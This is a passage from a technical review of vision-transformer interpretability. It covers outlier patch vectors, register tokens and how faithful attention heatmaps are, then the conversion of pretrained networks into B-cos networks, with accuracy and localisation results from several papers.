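Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contained. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector, compared with 22.8% from an outlier. Outliers were more useful for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one outlier gave an accuracy of 79.1%, not far below the class token's 87.3%, while one ordinary vector gave 17.1%. The researchers infer that the network reuses uninformative patches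 to store information about the whole image.

A heatmap that highlights such a patch may correctly show where the class token got its information in the last layer. But that information came from other parts of the image, so covering the patch of sky might hardly affect the output. Rollout can trace some of it back through the earlier attention matrices, but only by assuming a half-and-half mixture at every layer.

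Small models can have this problem too. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more networks and found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. The smaller of two OpenCLIP models had longer vectors than the larger one. The researchers also found that attention peaks and long vectors don't always coincide. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, a patch could dominate the attention map even though its vector had an ordinary length, so checking vector lengths will not catch every misleading peak.

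The pattern was different again in Swin, whose long vectors clustered on meaningful parts of the image. Classifying images from one of these vectors was only slightly more accurate than from an ordinary one (76.2% against 74.1%). For DINOv2's largest model, the figures were 68.3% and 50.0%. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so every model has some, even if none is unusually long.

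Such outliers could have affected rollout on the pretrained transformer in the MVTec AD experiment, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Rollout overlapped with the marked defects more than any other explanation in that experiment, which would be surprising if a few patches of empty background dominated its map.

### Cleaner maps are not always more faithful

To give the network somewhere else to store global information, Darcet and colleagues added a few learned vectors, called registers, alongside the patch vectors at the input and discarded them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible peaks, and they used four in most experiments. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or changed slightly. A method that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2's features but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP's.

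Adding registers requires retraining the network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small set of neurons produces the outliers in models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and used this to reduce the artefacts in a trained network without retraining it. The method edits those neurons' activations, so the cleaner map describes the edited network. A user who wants to explain the original network would have to check that the edit doesn't change its predictions.

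Moving global information into registers can also hide it from the heatmap. The attention output for the class token is a sum over the patches and the registers:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

Here $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ is a value vector. A heatmap shows only the weights in the first sum. Suppose the registers receive 0.9 of the attention and two patches receive 0.06 and 0.04. After rescaling, the heatmap shows the first patch at maximum importance, although all the patches together received only 0.1 of the attention.

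Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the normal output of four DINOv2 models with registers to the output when the class token in the last layer could attend only to the patches or only to the registers. In the two smaller models, with 21 and 86 million parameters, the patches alone almost perfectly reproduced how the network arranged images by similarity. They did not in the models with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and in the largest, the registers came closer to the full output than the patches did. For one image, the part of the output that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the whole, so the two were practically unrelated even though the attention map looked clean.

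Removing the registers would not fully solve the problem. The class token's residual connection also carries information from earlier layers past the last attention step, and Lappe and Giese found a similar disconnect in large models without registers. They recommend building future models without registers or this residual connection. For existing models, reporting what share of the class token's attention goes to the patches would at least let users see when the map covers only a small part of that attention. These tests used DINOv2's general-purpose features, and fine-tuning on a specific task might change how much information the class token gets from the patches.

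Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that the long vectors are only a symptom. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the class token, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they used the average of the final features instead.

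| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers did not help, and even DINO's transformer, known for its object-like attention, scored far below the ResNet. Two maps read from the same network can therefore give quite different impressions of what matters. The low scores also appeared at the start of supervised training on ImageNet and hardly changed afterwards, so they do not require long pretraining.

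Shi and colleagues also removed patches from the images, and the results suggest that a low score in this test doesn't just reflect a classifier that uses the background. Removing the half of the patches most similar to the class token did not reduce accuracy, while removing the 70% least similar lowered it by up to 60%. A heatmap of this similarity would therefore rank the patches mostly in the wrong order. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network spreads information about the object into the background because image-level labels don't specify where the object is and attention can connect any two patches.

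Restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised a small transformer's localisation score from 50.1% to 59.8%, which fits that explanation, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches had a similar effect on both measures. The accuracy loss makes the result harder to interpret, because the restricted network may also rely on different evidence.

### Turning a pretrained network into a B-cos network

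Fine-tuning can also be a way to obtain a built-in explanation. Researchers originally had to train B-cos networks from scratch. Arya and colleagues convert an ordinary pretrained network in four steps, which they call B-cosification:

1. Extend the first layer from three colour inputs to six. After normalisation, a colour value $s$ and its complement become $s'$ and $-s'$. Giving them the weights $w/2$ and $-w/2$ produces the same result as before, since $(w/2)\,s' + (-w/2)(-s') = w s'$.
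2. Treat every linear layer as a B-cos layer with $B = 1$, keeping the original weights and ReLUs. The network still computes the same outputs.
3. Set $B$ to 2 and remove the biases, which does change the outputs.
4. Fine-tune the network on its original task to recover its accuracy.

Increasing $B$ or reducing the biases gradually was not consistently better than changing them at once. Variants of ResNet-18 show how much each part matters. The localisation column gives the grid pointing game score for the map made by multiplying the network's input-dependent matrix by the image.

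| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 21.2% |
| Converted, but with $B = 1$ | 70.7% | 33.8% |
| Converted, but with biases | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Fully converted | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.7% | 88.0% |

The three converted versions differ by less than one point in accuracy and by more than 50 points in localisation. When the batch normalisation layers subtracted their average again, which acts as a bias, localisation fell to 28.8%, with an accuracy of 71.0%. But the effect of biases varied between networks. On a ResNet-50, keeping the ordinary biases lowered localisation by only 0.1 points.

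The next table compares accuracy and training time for some of the 12 converted networks. The speed-up is how much sooner a converted network matched the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 times |
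| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 9.0 times |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4 times |
| ViT-L with initial convolutional layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | None |

Arya and colleagues also report a 4.7-fold speedup for DenseNet-121 alongside their training curves. Averaged over the 12 networks, conversion was 5.2 times faster than training from scratch and gave 2.5 percentage points higher accuracy. Converted networks and those trained from scratch localised about equally well, and both did better than every post-hoc method tried on the two original networks tested.

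The speed-ups don't count the original pretraining. That is reasonable when the pretrained weights already exist, but the converted networks have had more training in total. When the B-cos networks also received 90 further epochs, ViT-S's deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 2.7. With the same extra training, ordinary networks were more accurate than the converted ones in 10 of the 12 cases, usually by less than 1.5 points. Conversion therefore usually lowers accuracy slightly. The ResNet-50 with newer weights lost more, falling 3.6 points below the original.

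They also converted the same ResNet-50 from five sets of starting weights. Random weights gave 72.7% accuracy and a localisation score of 88.8%. Supervised, DINO and CLIP weights gave 75.3% to 77.3% accuracy and localisation scores of 90.9% to 92.4%. Pretraining mainly helped the classifier, while most of the improvement in the heatmaps came from the B-cos design and the fine-tuning.

CLIP needed a different procedure because it compares images with text instead of choosing from fixed classes. Arya and colleagues trained a converted version to reproduce the original's image features. Trained on ImageNet photographs, the converted model was almost as accurate as the original at classifying ImageNet images from text descriptions (59% against 60%), but much less accurate on a dataset of car models (37% against 54%). A B-cos heatmap describes the converted model, so it is weak evidence about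 the original on tasks where their accuracy differs this much.

The converted CLIP's exact heatmaps were also diffuse. They became much sharper when the researchers explained a weighted average that favoured the image locations most similar to the text. However, the model classifies with its ordinary image features, so the sharper maps explain a quantity it doesn't use.
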